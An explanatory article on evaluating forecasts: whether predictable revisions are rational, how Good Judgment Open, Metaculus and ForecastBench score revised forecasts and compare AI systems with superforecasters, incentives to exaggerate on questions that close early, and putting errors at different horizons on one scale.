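In *Rational predictions often update predictably*, Gregory Lewis argues that a rational forecaster's revisions can move steadily in one direction. He says rationality requires only that the mean of the possible next forecasts equal the current forecast. If the possible revisions are skewed, most of them can still go the same way. Lewis disagrees with readers of forecasts who go further than Nordhaus and treat any steady movement in one direction as a mistake. He is partly replying to a remark by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a good reasoner's beliefs should follow a random walk.

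The clearest case is a question about whether an event will happen before a deadline. Suppose the event has a constant *hazard rate*, or chance per year of happening given that it has not happened yet, of 5 per cent. With T years left, the probability that it happens before the deadline is 1 − e^(−0.05T). For a ten-year deadline, this probability starts at 39 per cent and falls as the deadline approaches.

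| Years passed without the event | Probability | Change over the next year if nothing happens | Change if the event happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | −3 points | +61 points |
| 5 | 22% | −4 points | +78 points |
| 9 | 5% | −5 points | +95 points |

In the first year, the forecaster has a 95.1 per cent chance of lowering the probability by 3.11 points and a 4.9 per cent chance of raising it by 60.65 points. Weighted by probability, the fall and the rise are both 2.96 points, so the mean revision is zero. About 95 per cent of all yearly revisions are downward, but a forecaster who started at 20 per cent to anticipate the decline would be wrong, because the event happens before the deadline 39 per cent of the time.

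Movement averages out in the same way. If the event never happens, the movement from the ten yearly falls totals only 0.016, far below the expected 0.239. If it does happen, movement averages 0.58. Weighted by their probabilities, 61 and 39 per cent, these average 0.239. Augenblick and Rabin use a similar example, a politician who will win unless he makes a gaffe, to show that low movement on a single path can never prove a forecaster irrational.

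Lewis argues that skew is common even without a deadline. In his example, a forecaster might have given Emmanuel Macron a 60 per cent chance of winning the 2022 French presidential election. Someone who thinks Macron will probably win should also think that the next piece of evidence will probably favour him. Good news might raise the forecast to 63 per cent and bad news might lower it to 54. If good news is twice as likely as bad, the expected change is zero, but most revisions are upward.

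Forecasts of quantities can drift too. A new company has a small chance of becoming very valuable, so its expected value will usually fall as it fails to take off, and occasionally jump. Expected dates can also drift. With a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, the expected wait is always 20 years, so the expected date becomes a year later for every year that passes without the event. Forecast dates for advanced AI can move later for the same reason.

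Lewis also warns against treating someone as a better forecaster because the consensus keeps moving towards their view. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives 90 per cent to each of ten events, and an overconfident forecaster gives 99 per cent. Nine of the events happen. In those cases the crowd's probability rises towards the forecaster's, so the forecaster seems to have been ahead of everyone. But the forecaster's average Brier score is 0.098, worse than the crowd's 0.090, because the one miss raises the forecaster's score relative to the crowd's by more than the nine successes lower it.

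### Drift and correlation

Lewis's argument does not excuse the forecasters in Nordhaus's study, because even when revisions are skewed, their mean is still zero after any earlier revision. In the deadline example, the expected next revision is zero even when the forecaster has just lowered the probability. Across many such questions, both a and b in Nordhaus's regression will be close to zero, even though nearly every revision is downward.

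The regression can be badly misleading when run on a single question. If the event never happens, each yearly fall in the forecast is about 5 per cent larger than the one before, so the regression fits perfectly with a b of 1.05. An evaluator would conclude that the forecaster was extraordinarily slow to update, even though every forecast was correct. The rare jumps that balance the falls are all on other questions.

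Evaluators should therefore test means and correlations over many events and ignore how often successive revisions go the same way. They also need to include every question, whether or not the event happened. For rare events, even a fair sample may contain no jumps. Twenty independent questions, each with a hazard rate of 0.5 per cent a year and a ten-year deadline, have a 37 per cent chance of containing no event. In that case, every revision in the record would be downward.

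Based on simulations, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a rough minimum of 3 for the sum of the starting values of p(1 − p) in their test. Reaching that sum takes 13 questions like the one with a 5 per cent hazard rate, or 65 like the one with a 0.5 per cent hazard rate.

The choice of test also matters. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who receive a series of equally reliable signals about a yes-or-no event, and gave some of them a particular fault. The table shows the percentage of 100-path samples in which each test rejected the forecasters as irrational. A rational forecaster should fail 5 per cent of the time.

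| Simulated forecaster | Mean revision | Regression on the previous revision | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Gives new evidence 85% of its proper weight | 8 | 14 | 63 |
| Gives new evidence 120% of its proper weight | 3 | 14 | 62 |
| Keeps 95% of the weight of earlier evidence at each step | 3 | 24 | 70 |
| Starts at 0.6 when the true probability is 0.5 | 52 | 6 | 6 |

The movement test was the best at detecting mistakes in weighing evidence, and the regression missed most of them. Only the test of the mean was much good at detecting a wrong starting point. These results come from one simple type of problem, and Augenblick and Rabin expect the regression to do better when a forecaster overreacts to news and corrects the mistake at the next revision.

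### Consistent but inaccurate

Revisions can look rational without reflecting any skill, as with the oil forecasts taken from a simulated random walk. Even when the outcomes are known, a forecaster who misses half the relevant news can pass all these tests, because the forecasts are right on average given the half they did see. In *Are internally consistent forecasts rational?*, Tian, Doko Tchatoka and Goodwin (2023) derive conditions under which forecasts that contain an irrational error still have the variances and correlations of rational ones.

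In Brier's sample of rain forecasts, it rained on 30 per cent of occasions. A forecaster who gave 30 per cent every time would never have revised a forecast before the outcome. The final steps to 1 or 0 would have averaged zero, and their squares would have averaged 0.21, which is the 0.3 × 0.7 that the movement rule requires. But 0.21 would also have been the forecaster's Brier score, more than twice the score of the actual forecasts, which distinguished wet days from dry ones.

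## How should a forecast that is revised many times be scored?

Tests of revisions don't measure accuracy, so an evaluator also has to score the forecasts against the outcome. If the forecaster revised many times, the score depends heavily on which forecasts the evaluator includes.

Suppose a question opens at the end of 2020 and asks whether the country in the wind-power example will have at least 50 gigawatts at the end of 2024. One forecaster answers it throughout the four years. The country reaches 56 gigawatts, so the question resolves yes.

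| Months before the target date | Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 48 to 24 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| 24 to 12 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 12 to 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 |
| Last month | 0.95 | 0.0025 |

The score at the start, 0.49, shows how well the forecaster did four years ahead. This is a *snapshot score*, the score of the forecast that stood at one chosen horizon. A snapshot taken 18 months ahead would be 0.25. The *closing score*, 0.0025, is a snapshot taken just before the question closes, when nearly all the news is in, so it reveals almost nothing about long-range skill. The *time-averaged score* is

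(24 × 0.49 + 12 × 0.25 + 11 × 0.04 + 1 × 0.0025)/48 = 0.317.

This is the score a reader could expect from the forecast standing on a randomly chosen day in the four years.

Suppose a second forecaster joins a year before the target date and makes the same forecasts as the first from then on. The second forecaster's average is (11 × 0.04 + 0.0025)/12 = 0.037, which makes them look more than eight times as accurate as the first, although the two never disagreed. This average covers only the last year, and the first forecaster's average for that year is also 0.037.

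### Averaging daily scores

The Good Judgment Project, a research project on crowd forecasting, averaged each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the days when that person had an active forecast. Its public successor, Good Judgment Open, does the same. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, last updated in August 2023, each forecast carries forward until the forecaster replaces it, and the days before the first forecast have no score. The site uses the 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, so it would report 0.633 and 0.074 for the two forecasters here.

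Carrying forecasts forward penalizes neglect. Someone who forecast 0.3 at the start and never updated it would have an average score of 0.49 instead of 0.317. GJ Open also doesn't let anyone withdraw a forecast, because people would withdraw when they saw a bad score coming.

The plain average still favors late entrants. For its leaderboards, GJ Open therefore subtracts the crowd's median score on the same days from the forecaster's average. It then multiplies the difference by the participation rate, which is the share of possible days on which the forecaster had a forecast standing. This counts each day without a forecast as a tie with the crowd.

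Suppose everyone else in a large crowd says 0.4 for the first three years and 0.7 in the last. On the 0-to-1 scale, the first forecaster's relative score is +0.024, slightly worse than the crowd. The late entrant beats the crowd by 0.053 on average, but for only a quarter of the time, so their score is −0.013. The late entrant wins because the first forecaster spent two years further from the truth than the crowd. If the crowd had said 0.2 for those three years, the first forecaster would have scored −0.186 and won. This rule rewards people for entering early if they expect to beat the crowd and for waiting if they don't.

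Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, object to the incentive to start forecasting late. In their example, two people give 25 per cent to an event that happens, the first for two days and the second only on the second day. The second gets half the penalty, despite having had more information. Their alternative weights each day's error by the square root of the number of days since the question opened, so later errors count more, and assigns the worst possible score to every day without a forecast. Applied monthly to the wind-power question, on the 0-to-1 scale, it gives the first forecaster 0.26 and the late entrant 0.67.

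This goes too far if the aim is to find good judgement. The late entrant gets a far worse score even though none of their forecasts was worse, and could have improved it greatly by entering 0.5 at the start and leaving it unchanged for three years. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* gives the example of Bob, a brilliant forecaster who takes part only long enough to show his skill. Anyone deciding whose advice to take might reasonably prefer Bob to a more diligent but less accurate rival.

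### Metaculus's baseline and peer scores

Metaculus, another large forecasting site, averages logarithmic scores over time. Its *Scores FAQ* describes two main versions. The *baseline score* compares a forecast with chance. For a yes-or-no question it equals 100 × (1 + log₂ p), where p is the probability given to what happened, so 50 per cent scores 0 and certainty in the right answer scores 100. The *peer score* is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's. Both versions give a score of zero for the time before a forecaster's first forecast.

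| Score for the wind-power question | First forecaster | Late entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.317 | 0.037 |
| Brier score relative to the crowd (lower is better) | +0.024 | −0.013 |
| Baseline score (higher is better) | −19 | +17 |
| Peer score (higher is better) | −5 | +4 |

A forecast of 50 per cent gets a baseline score of zero, so Metaculus in effect enters 50 per cent for the late entrant's missing three years. That scores better than the first forecaster's 30 per cent because the event happened. But if 30 per cent was the right probability four years ahead, forecasting it would score about +12 on average over many such questions, compared with zero for waiting. Entering early therefore raises a well-calibrated forecaster's average score, even though it can lower the score on a single question.

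Metaculus also uses "spot" scores, which score a forecast at a single moment. Unless Metaculus announces otherwise, that moment is when it first reveals the Community Prediction, its crowd forecast. A spot score can also be a closing score, and there is a dispute over closing scores in Metaculus's AI tournament.

In an essay on its late-2023 scoring changes, Metaculus says it prefers time averages because they encourage people to update, which gives readers accurate forecasts in real time. It acknowledges that someone with excellent judgement but no time to update can score poorly, and suggests two possible leaderboards based on snapshots. One would use the last forecast before the site reveals the Community Prediction, and the other would use the forecast standing a tenth of the way through the question's life. On the wind-power question, the second snapshot would fall after about five months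 and give the first forecaster a Brier score of 0.49, regardless of later revisions.

### Easy questions and borrowed forecasts

Time averaging does not remove the incentive to choose easy questions, which can be strong. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) show in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster whose average Brier score is p(1 − p) can expect to worsen it by answering any question with a true probability between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. A forecaster with an average of 0.09 would therefore protect it by skipping every question with a true probability between 10 and 90 per cent. A forecast between 30 and 70 per cent would worsen their average whatever happened.

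Relative scores mostly remove the reward for easy questions because the crowd does well on them too. If the crowd gives 5 per cent to something that a forecaster knows won't happen, the forecaster can gain only 0.0025 on the 0-to-1 scale. However, someone who wants the best *average* relative score has a reason to skip the question, since such a small gain could lower a good average. Adding up relative scores, as GJ Open does within a tournament, removes that reason.

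Adding up scores can also reward people for answering more questions. *Metaculus introduces new forecast scores* describes the site's Baseline Accuracy leaderboard, which ranks people by the sum of their baseline scores. These scores compare forecasts with chance, which is easy to beat, so answering more questions usually raises the total. Metaculus tried ranking by average peer score instead, but the winners were people who had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. It then required at least 30 questions, and the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Finally, for anyone who had answered fewer than 40 questions, it added imaginary questions with scores of zero to bring the number of questions to 40.

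Someone who knows nothing about the subject can also expect a positive peer score by copying the Community Prediction, which usually scores better than most of the forecasters who contribute to it. Metaculus therefore hides the Community Prediction for a period after many questions open. Peer scores also reward people who look for questions where others have not updated their old forecasts.

### ForecastBench

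In each round of ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison of AI systems with people, participants submit their forecasts by the same date and can't revise them. The "dataset" questions in Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) ask about regularly updated figures, such as share prices, at eight set horizons: 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days, and 3, 5 and 10 years. Because each forecast is made at a single time, the forecasts at any one horizon form a fixed-horizon record. "Market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and ask for a single forecast, however distant the deadline.

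Within a ForecastBench round, nobody enters late or leaves an outdated forecast in place. Participants can't gain much by skipping questions either, because the benchmark fills in 50 per cent for a missing forecast on a dataset question and, in the original design, the crowd's forecast for a missing one on a market question. But an AI system that joins a year later answers different questions, which may be easier or harder.

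In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger deal with this by adjusting each Brier score for the difficulty of the question. On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the market's squared error on the day forecasts were due. If the wind-power question had been on ForecastBench and the market had agreed with the crowd, the first forecaster's opening forecast of 0.3 would have an adjusted score of 0.49 − 0.36 = +0.13. A newcomer who said 0.8 a year before the target date would score 0.04 − 0.09 = −0.05. Each score compares the forecaster with the market on the same day, so the newcomer gets no credit for arriving later.

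Dataset questions have no market price, so Bastani and colleagues estimate their difficulty with a two-way fixed effects model. It treats each score as the sum of a forecaster's usual error, the question's difficulty and noise, and estimates the first two together. Suppose forecasters A and B average 0.10 and 0.15 on one set of questions, and B and C both average 0.25 on a later set. The model estimates that the later set was harder by 0.10 and that A is better than C by 0.05, whereas the raw averages of A and C differ by 0.15. *An IRT forecasting model* makes a similar joint estimate with item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sat different tests.

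This comparison of A and C depends on B being equally good both times. ForecastBench needs such links for its main result because its superforecasters (people with excellent records in earlier tournaments) gave their forecasts in July 2024, and most AI systems joined later. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) finds several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but warns that the extrapolation grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* makes the same criticism, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the result. The first three-year forecasts from the July 2024 round won't come due until July 2027, so the dataset scores so far cover horizons of a year or less.

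The adjustment for market questions subtracts the market's full error, which favours anyone whose questions happened to be hard for the market. In *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted on a forum, Dominus (2026) found that when the market's squared error rises by 1 unit, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.67. The resulting bias was tiny for the superforecasters' mix of questions. Dominus also reports that in the institute's own simulations, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with true skill, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

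Since March 2026 the leaderboard has displayed a "Brier Index", which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as 100 × (1 − √Brier score). They called it strictly proper, but for a single question it equals 100 × (1 − absolute error), which rewards exaggerated forecasts. After a reader pointed this out, the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged the mistake and explained that it doesn't affect the ranking.

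The index is also hard to compare between dates, because ForecastBench adds the average difficulty of all its market questions back to the adjusted score before taking the square root. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 between April and August 2026 because the pool of questions had become harder. Their forecasts and their adjusted score of −0.0173 had not changed.

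### Questions that close early

The wind-power question could only close at the end of 2024. If it had asked whether the country would reach 50 gigawatts *by* then, GJ Open would generally have closed it as soon as the country did. Averaging scores over only the days the question was open would then give forecasters a reason to overstate the probability.

Sempere and Lawsen prove this with a question that has a 10 per cent chance of resolving yes after two weeks and otherwise resolves no after a year. The forecaster says p for the first two weeks and 0 after that. If the event happens, p stood for the question's whole life, so the average score is (1 − p)². If it doesn't, p stood for only 2 weeks out of 52, so the average score is (2/52)p². The expected score is

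0.1(1 − p)² + 0.9 × (2/52)p²,

which is lowest at p = 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) = 0.74. Someone who believes the probability is 10 per cent should say 74.

The incentive to exaggerate gets stronger as the early period gets shorter. For an event with a 1 per cent chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question, Sempere and Lawsen put the best answer at 99.86 per cent. They got that figure by entering 1 in their formula where 0.01 belongs. The correct answer is about 88 per cent, still a large exaggeration.

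The problem also arises when the event could happen at various times. Suppose the country can reach 50 gigawatts only at the end of a year. At the start, the forecaster gives each of the four years a 7.5 per cent chance and gives "not by 2024" the remaining 70 per cent. The first year's forecast makes up the whole average if the event happens after one year, half after two, a third after three, and a quarter after four or if it does not happen by 2024. A yes therefore has an expected weight of 0.075 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 0.156, and a no has 0.7/4 = 0.175. The first-year forecast with the best expected score is 0.156/(0.156 + 0.175), or 47 per cent, although the forecaster believes the chance is 30 per cent.

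| Year, if the event has not happened yet | True probability | Answer with the best expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 47% |
| 2 | 24% | 32% |
| 3 | 18% | 20% |
| 4 | 10% | 10% |

An honest forecaster would have an expected Brier score of 0.201, and one who exaggerated in this way would get 0.190.

The remedy is to add up the daily scores and divide by the question's *planned* life, counting the days after an early resolution as zero. Each year's forecast then has a weight of a quarter whatever happens. In the first year, yes has a weight of 0.3/4 and no has 0.7/4, so the best answer is 30 per cent, the honest forecast. The honest forecast is also best in every later year. The honest forecaster now expects a score of 0.143 and the exaggerator 0.152.

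Metaculus uses this remedy, which it calls "score truncation", and explains it by treating each day as a separate question. Proper daily scores add up to a proper total only if the organizers fix each day's weight in advance. If the total is divided by the number of days the question was actually open, the weights depend on the outcome.

Truncation can make a correct forecaster's baseline score look poor. Someone who said 90 per cent from the start of a four-year question would score only 21 if the event happened after a year, because the other three years count as zero. Truncation has the opposite effect on Brier scores, where zero is perfect, so questions that resolve early look easy. An evaluator should therefore compare totals only on the same questions or relative to the crowd.

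It is unclear how much early closing distorts real forecasts. Sempere and Lawsen cite a GJ Open question on whether Prayut Chan-o-cha would cease to be prime minister of Thailand before 23 April 2021. The crowd's probability started too high, but they doubt that anyone inflated it deliberately, and one question isn't enough to distinguish a bad incentive from an ordinary mistake.

Impatience can distort long-range forecasts even under a proper rule. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1 per cent on the site CSET-Foretell about a question on antitrust lawsuits. The forecaster would soon earn a lot of points if the question resolved yes, but a no would take years, by which time the forecaster expected not to care. Truncation can't fix this, because the forecaster is no longer trying to maximize the expected score.

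### When to use a snapshot and when to use an average

A snapshot score is better for measuring skill at a particular distance, such as four years ahead, because it doesn't depend on how often the forecaster revised afterwards. The evaluator should choose the horizon before seeing the outcomes and shouldn't let participants see each other's forecasts first. However, one snapshot per question provides little evidence, and participants who know the snapshot date may neglect their forecasts until just before it.

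A time average is better when people will use the forecast throughout the question's life, as a government might during a long crisis, because it rewards keeping the forecast up to date. The average should cover the question's planned life, and forecasters should be compared over the same days. A time average is a poor measure of long-range skill because it mixes horizons. Someone who forecasts badly four years ahead but follows the news quickly can have the same average as someone with the opposite strengths.

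An evaluator who has the complete record can avoid some of that mixing by averaging each year separately. On the original wind-power question, the first forecaster's yearly Brier scores are 0.49, 0.49, 0.25 and 0.037. The late entrant has a score only for the final year, also 0.037.

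## How can errors at different horizons be put on one scale?

Scoring each year separately avoids mixing horizons, but evaluators often want one overall comparison of forecasters who predicted different distances ahead. The simplest solution is to compare only forecasts with the same target and horizon, and discard the rest. Other methods keep more of the forecasts, but they require assumptions about how fast errors should grow with horizon, or about what a forecaster would have predicted at a horizon they weren't asked about.

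### Matching on horizon and target

Two forecasts with the same target and the same horizon also have the same origin. Both forecasters could have seen the same news, so their errors can be compared without correction. For the two wind-power forecasters, comparing only such forecasts leaves a single pair and discards the first forecaster's other five forecasts for the end of 2024.

An evaluator comparing long-range records may have to pair forecasts whose origins don't match exactly. Suppose one agency forecasts oil demand ten years ahead every January from 1990 to 2015, and another forecasts the same calendar years but publishes only every fifth July, starting in 1992. If the evaluator accepts origins six months apart, there are five pairs, and 21 of the first agency's 26 forecasts go unused.

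The July forecaster also has six more months of news. If demand follows a random walk, this lowers the mean squared error of a ten-year forecast by 5 per cent, from 10 times the yearly variance to 9.5, and that of a one-year forecast by half. The gap an evaluator tolerates should therefore be small compared with the horizon. Yetman makes a similar point about researchers who group forecasts under labels such as "this year". A forecaster in December already knows most of the year's data, while one in January knows almost none.

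Matching also makes it harder to tell skill from luck. Krüger and Plett built 80 per cent ranges for US growth and inflation from past forecast errors, and compared them with the ranges implied by the Survey of Professional Forecasters. They scored each range by adding its width to ten times how far the outcome fell outside it, so lower scores are better. Over all horizons, the ranges from past errors scored 4.07 for growth, against the survey's 4.48, and 2.66 for inflation, against the survey's 3.35.

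They tested these differences at eight horizons, with only 36 to 42 forecasts at each. After a correction for multiple tests, the ranges from past errors were significantly better than the other set at the three shortest horizons for growth and at four of the five shortest for inflation. Beyond about 60 weeks, neither set was significantly better.

### Skill scores

An evaluator can avoid discarding forecasts by creating the missing partner. For every forecast in the record, a simple rule produces a benchmark forecast of the same target from the same origin. The skill score is then

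skill = 1 − S/S_b,

where S is the forecaster's average score and S_b is the benchmark's. This version suits squared error, the Brier score and the CRPS, for which a perfect score is zero. A skill of 1 means perfect forecasts, 0 means no better than the benchmark, and a negative number means worse.

Brier's ten sample forecasts of rain scored 0.095 on the modern scale, and a constant forecast of 30 per cent would have scored 0.21, so their skill was 1 − 0.095/0.21 = 0.55. That benchmark had an unfair advantage because 30 per cent was the frequency of rain in the sample itself, which nobody could have known beforehand. A fair benchmark would have used the frequency of rain in earlier records.

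The conclusion can depend on the choice of benchmark. Suppose the country in the wind-power example had 18, 21, 25 and 29 gigawatts at the ends of 2017 to 2020, and 34, 40, 47 and 56 at the ends of the next four years. The forecaster's mean squared error was 31.5 for the four three-year forecasts and 2.5 for the four one-year forecasts. The table compares these errors with those of three benchmarks.

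| Benchmark | Squared error, three years | Skill, three years | Squared error, one year | Skill, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity stays the same | 300.5 | 0.90 | 47.75 | 0.95 |
| Last year's increase in gigawatts repeats | 27.5 | −0.15 | 1.75 | −0.43 |
| Last year's percentage growth repeats | 2.4 | −12.1 | 0.19 | −12.3 |

The forecaster does much better than the first benchmark, slightly worse than the second and much worse than the third. The first, "capacity stays the same", is too easy to beat when capacity has been growing every year. The third does so well because growth happened to stay between 16 and 19 per cent a year, and an evaluator who picks it after seeing that is using hindsight. The benchmark should use only data available at the origin, and the evaluator should choose it before looking at the outcomes.

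The table also shows that small errors don't imply skill. The squared errors at one year are less than a tenth of those at three years, but the forecaster did worse relative to the second benchmark at one year than at three.

Even a skill score doesn't put all horizons on quite the same scale, because the highest possible skill depends on the horizon. For the mean-reverting series from earlier with φ = 0.9, the best possible forecast h periods ahead has a skill of φ^(2h) if the benchmark is the long-run mean and (1 − φ^h)/2 if the benchmark is no change.

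| Horizon | Skill against the long-run mean | Skill against no change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.33 |

The forecaster's skill falls sharply with distance when measured against the long-run mean and grows when measured against "no change", although nobody could have done better at either horizon. The long-run mean is a poor forecast for the next period but a good one for ten periods ahead, while the reverse is true of "no change". A skill of 0.12 ten periods ahead may therefore be the best anyone could do.

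The evaluator should also average the forecaster's and the benchmark's scores across questions before dividing one by the other. Suppose the benchmark gives an event a 20 per cent chance and the forecaster believes the same. The benchmark's Brier score will be 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Dividing the forecaster's score by the benchmark's on each question therefore makes the same error count 16 times as much when the event doesn't happen. The forecaster would get the best expected result by reporting 1.5 per cent instead of 20.

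With log scores, evaluators usually subtract the benchmark's score instead of dividing by it, because the log score of a density has no best possible value. Metaculus calculates its peer scores this way, using the other forecasters as the benchmark.

Two common benchmarks for forecasting the cost of a technology are Moore's law, generalized to mean that cost falls by a steady percentage each year, and Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compares their errors at each horizon. In the vast majority of cases, the two missed in the same direction by similar amounts, so the choice of benchmark would often make little difference to a forecaster's skill score.

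### Dividing by the expected spread

A skill score divides a forecast's error by the error a benchmark actually made. An evaluator can instead divide by the error expected at that horizon, given how much the quantity usually varies. This works even for a single forecast, but it requires a model of how errors grow with the horizon.

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derive such a model for technology costs. They assume that the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock with variance K². The forecaster estimates the trend as the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it h years from the current cost.

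The error has two parts. As in a random walk, the h future shocks together have a variance of hK². The estimated trend is an average of m noisy changes, so its variance is K²/m. An error in the trend repeats every year, which multiplies it by h and its variance by h². The past shocks that distort the trend are independent of the future ones, so the variances add up:

variance of the error = K²(h + h²/m).

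With m = 5, the factor in brackets is 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 for a one-year forecast and 10 + 100/5 = 30 for a ten-year forecast. The ten-year variance is therefore 25 times as large, and the typical error is five times as large. If the forecaster knew the trend exactly, the typical error would be about 3.2 times as large. The table gives the factor for other horizons.

| Horizon in years | Trend from 5 yearly changes | Trend from 16 yearly changes | Trend known |
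|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.06 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 5 |
| 10 | 30 | 16.3 | 10 |
| 20 | 100 | 45 | 20 |

Most of the expected squared error comes from future shocks at horizons shorter than m years, and from error in the estimated trend at longer horizons.

In practice K is unknown too, and a volatile technology sometimes looks steady over five yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond show that dividing by an estimated K raises the expected squared result by a further factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 when m = 5. The expected values become 2.4 and 60, but their ratio remains 25.

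They tested the formula on historical costs, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. Of 66 technologies, they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount, including transistors, solar panels, beer and many industrial chemicals. For every possible year, they estimated the trend using only the previous five changes in cost, then forecast the cost in each later year in the data. This produced 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, though many of their errors overlap, so they are far from independent.

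Errors grew with horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as it implies. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to correlation between successive years, since a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added one parameter for this correlation, with the same value for every technology, and the formula then fitted the errors well at horizons from 1 to 20 years. However, they chose the value of 0.63 to match those errors, and a more direct estimate gave only 0.25. With 0.63, the factors for m = 5 become about 1.2 and 51, so a ten-year error is typically 6.6 times as large as a one-year error.

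Farmer and Lafond, for example, estimated from 33 yearly changes up to 2013 that the price of a solar module fell by about 10 per cent a year, with a K of 0.15. The simple formula then gives an expected spread, in logarithms, of 0.15 × √(1 + 1/33) = 0.15 for a one-year forecast and 0.15 × √(10 + 100/33) = 0.54 for a ten-year forecast.

Suppose one forecaster's one-year forecast was too low by 0.2 in logarithms, so the price was 22 per cent higher than forecast. Another's ten-year forecast was too low by 0.5, so the price was 65 per cent higher. The one-year error is 1.3 times the expected spread at that horizon and the ten-year error is 0.9 times, so the ten-year forecast was better for its horizon. The correlated version raises the expected ten-year spread to 0.73, which lowers the ten-year ratio to 0.7.

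The results are an imperfect benchmark, partly because Farmer and Lafond selected technologies by their improvement over the full history, which a forecaster at the time couldn't have seen. This excluded nuclear power and crude oil, whose costs did not fall. Costs also tended to fall a little more slowly than predicted at long horizons, although this bias was not significant up to 11 years ahead.

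Errors in other fields can follow a very different curve. For German growth, Krüger and Plett describe the spread with an S-shaped function of the horizon h in weeks:

σ_h = θ₁/(1 + exp(−(h − θ₂)/θ₃)).

Here θ₁ is the level that the spread approaches at long horizons, θ₂ is the horizon at which it reaches half that level, and θ₃ controls how gradually the spread rises. In the German data, the typical error rises steeply between about 20 and 70 weeks and hardly changes beyond 80. Dividing these errors by Farmer and Lafond's formula would make the longest forecasts look much better than they should.

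Krüger and Plett also built ranges with two more flexible methods. With one of them, the 80 per cent range in mid-September is more than five times as wide for the next year as for the current one, so an error of half a point is unusually large for the current year but ordinary for the next. When they estimated the S-shaped curve with each year left out in turn, their ranges contained 79 per cent of the outcomes for the omitted years.

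The main danger of dividing errors by an expected spread is that some periods are much less predictable than others. Because of the pandemic, forecasts of 2020 growth made before mid-March 2020 were far outside Krüger and Plett's ranges. Dividing by the usual spread makes all of these forecasters look terrible. Matching forecasts or using a skill score would help, since rival forecasters and simple benchmarks missed the pandemic too.

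The spread also shouldn't come from the forecaster being judged, because dividing forecasters' errors by their own stated ranges would reward them for overstating their uncertainty. The US survey's 80 per cent ranges for inflation contained 86 per cent of the outcomes and averaged 2.25 points wide, against 1.25 for ranges that combined Krüger and Plett's methods.

### Converting calendar-year forecasts

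Evaluators can also try to work out what a forecaster would have said at a different horizon. Economists do this with calendar-year surveys, usually by weighting the two forecasts by the months left in the year:

twelve-month forecast ≈ (k/12) × this year's forecast + ((12 − k)/12) × next year's forecast.

In Yetman's example of a forecast made in October, k is 3. If the forecaster expects inflation of 2 per cent this year and 4 per cent next year, the approximation is 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 4 = 3.5 per cent.

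Yetman measured an average error of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points for this method, but some errors were much larger. For forecasts of 2001 inflation made in the second quarter, the median approximation was 0.6 points above the median of the real forecasts. The gap was similar in 2007 to 2009. The United States was in recession in these years, and during a recession this year's conditions are an especially poor guide to next year's.

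Yetman offers a partial correction. Long-range forecasts of inflation tend to stay near some anchor, such as a central bank's target, while short-range forecasts follow current inflation. The anchor's influence grows quickly over the first months of the horizon and then levels off, so a twelve-month forecast is closer to the anchor than the usual average implies. Yetman therefore gives more weight to next year's forecast, by an amount estimated for each forecaster. This reduced the average absolute error by 13 per cent and the squared error by 21 per cent.

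In *Approximating Fixed-Horizon Forecasts Using Fixed-Event Forecasts*, Knüppel and Vladu (2025) derive the weights that minimize the expected squared error of the approximation. These can be very different from the usual weights because annual inflation is often measured as the change in the average price level from one year to the next. Measured this way, this year's inflation depends heavily on last year's price rises.

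Suppose prices rose by 0.5 per cent a month throughout last year, and in January a forecaster expects them to rise by 0.2 per cent a month from now on. The forecast for the next twelve months is then about 2.4 per cent. But this year's average price level will be about 4 per cent above last year's, mostly because of last year's increases. In January the usual method puts all its weight on the forecast for this year, so it gives 4 per cent. The forecast for next year is 2.4 per cent, which matches the twelve-month forecast the researcher wants.

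In their 2016 working paper, Knüppel and Vladu calculated weights for surveys by Consensus Economics. The target was growth or inflation from one quarter to the same quarter a year later.

| Survey month | Usual weight on this year's forecast | Best weight for inflation | Best weight for GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| June | 0.50 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| September | 0.25 | −0.07 | −0.08 |
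| December | 0.00 | 0.08 | −0.03 |

The weight on this year's forecast can be negative because next year's figure still depends a little on price changes early this year, and subtracting part of this year's forecast removes some of their effect.

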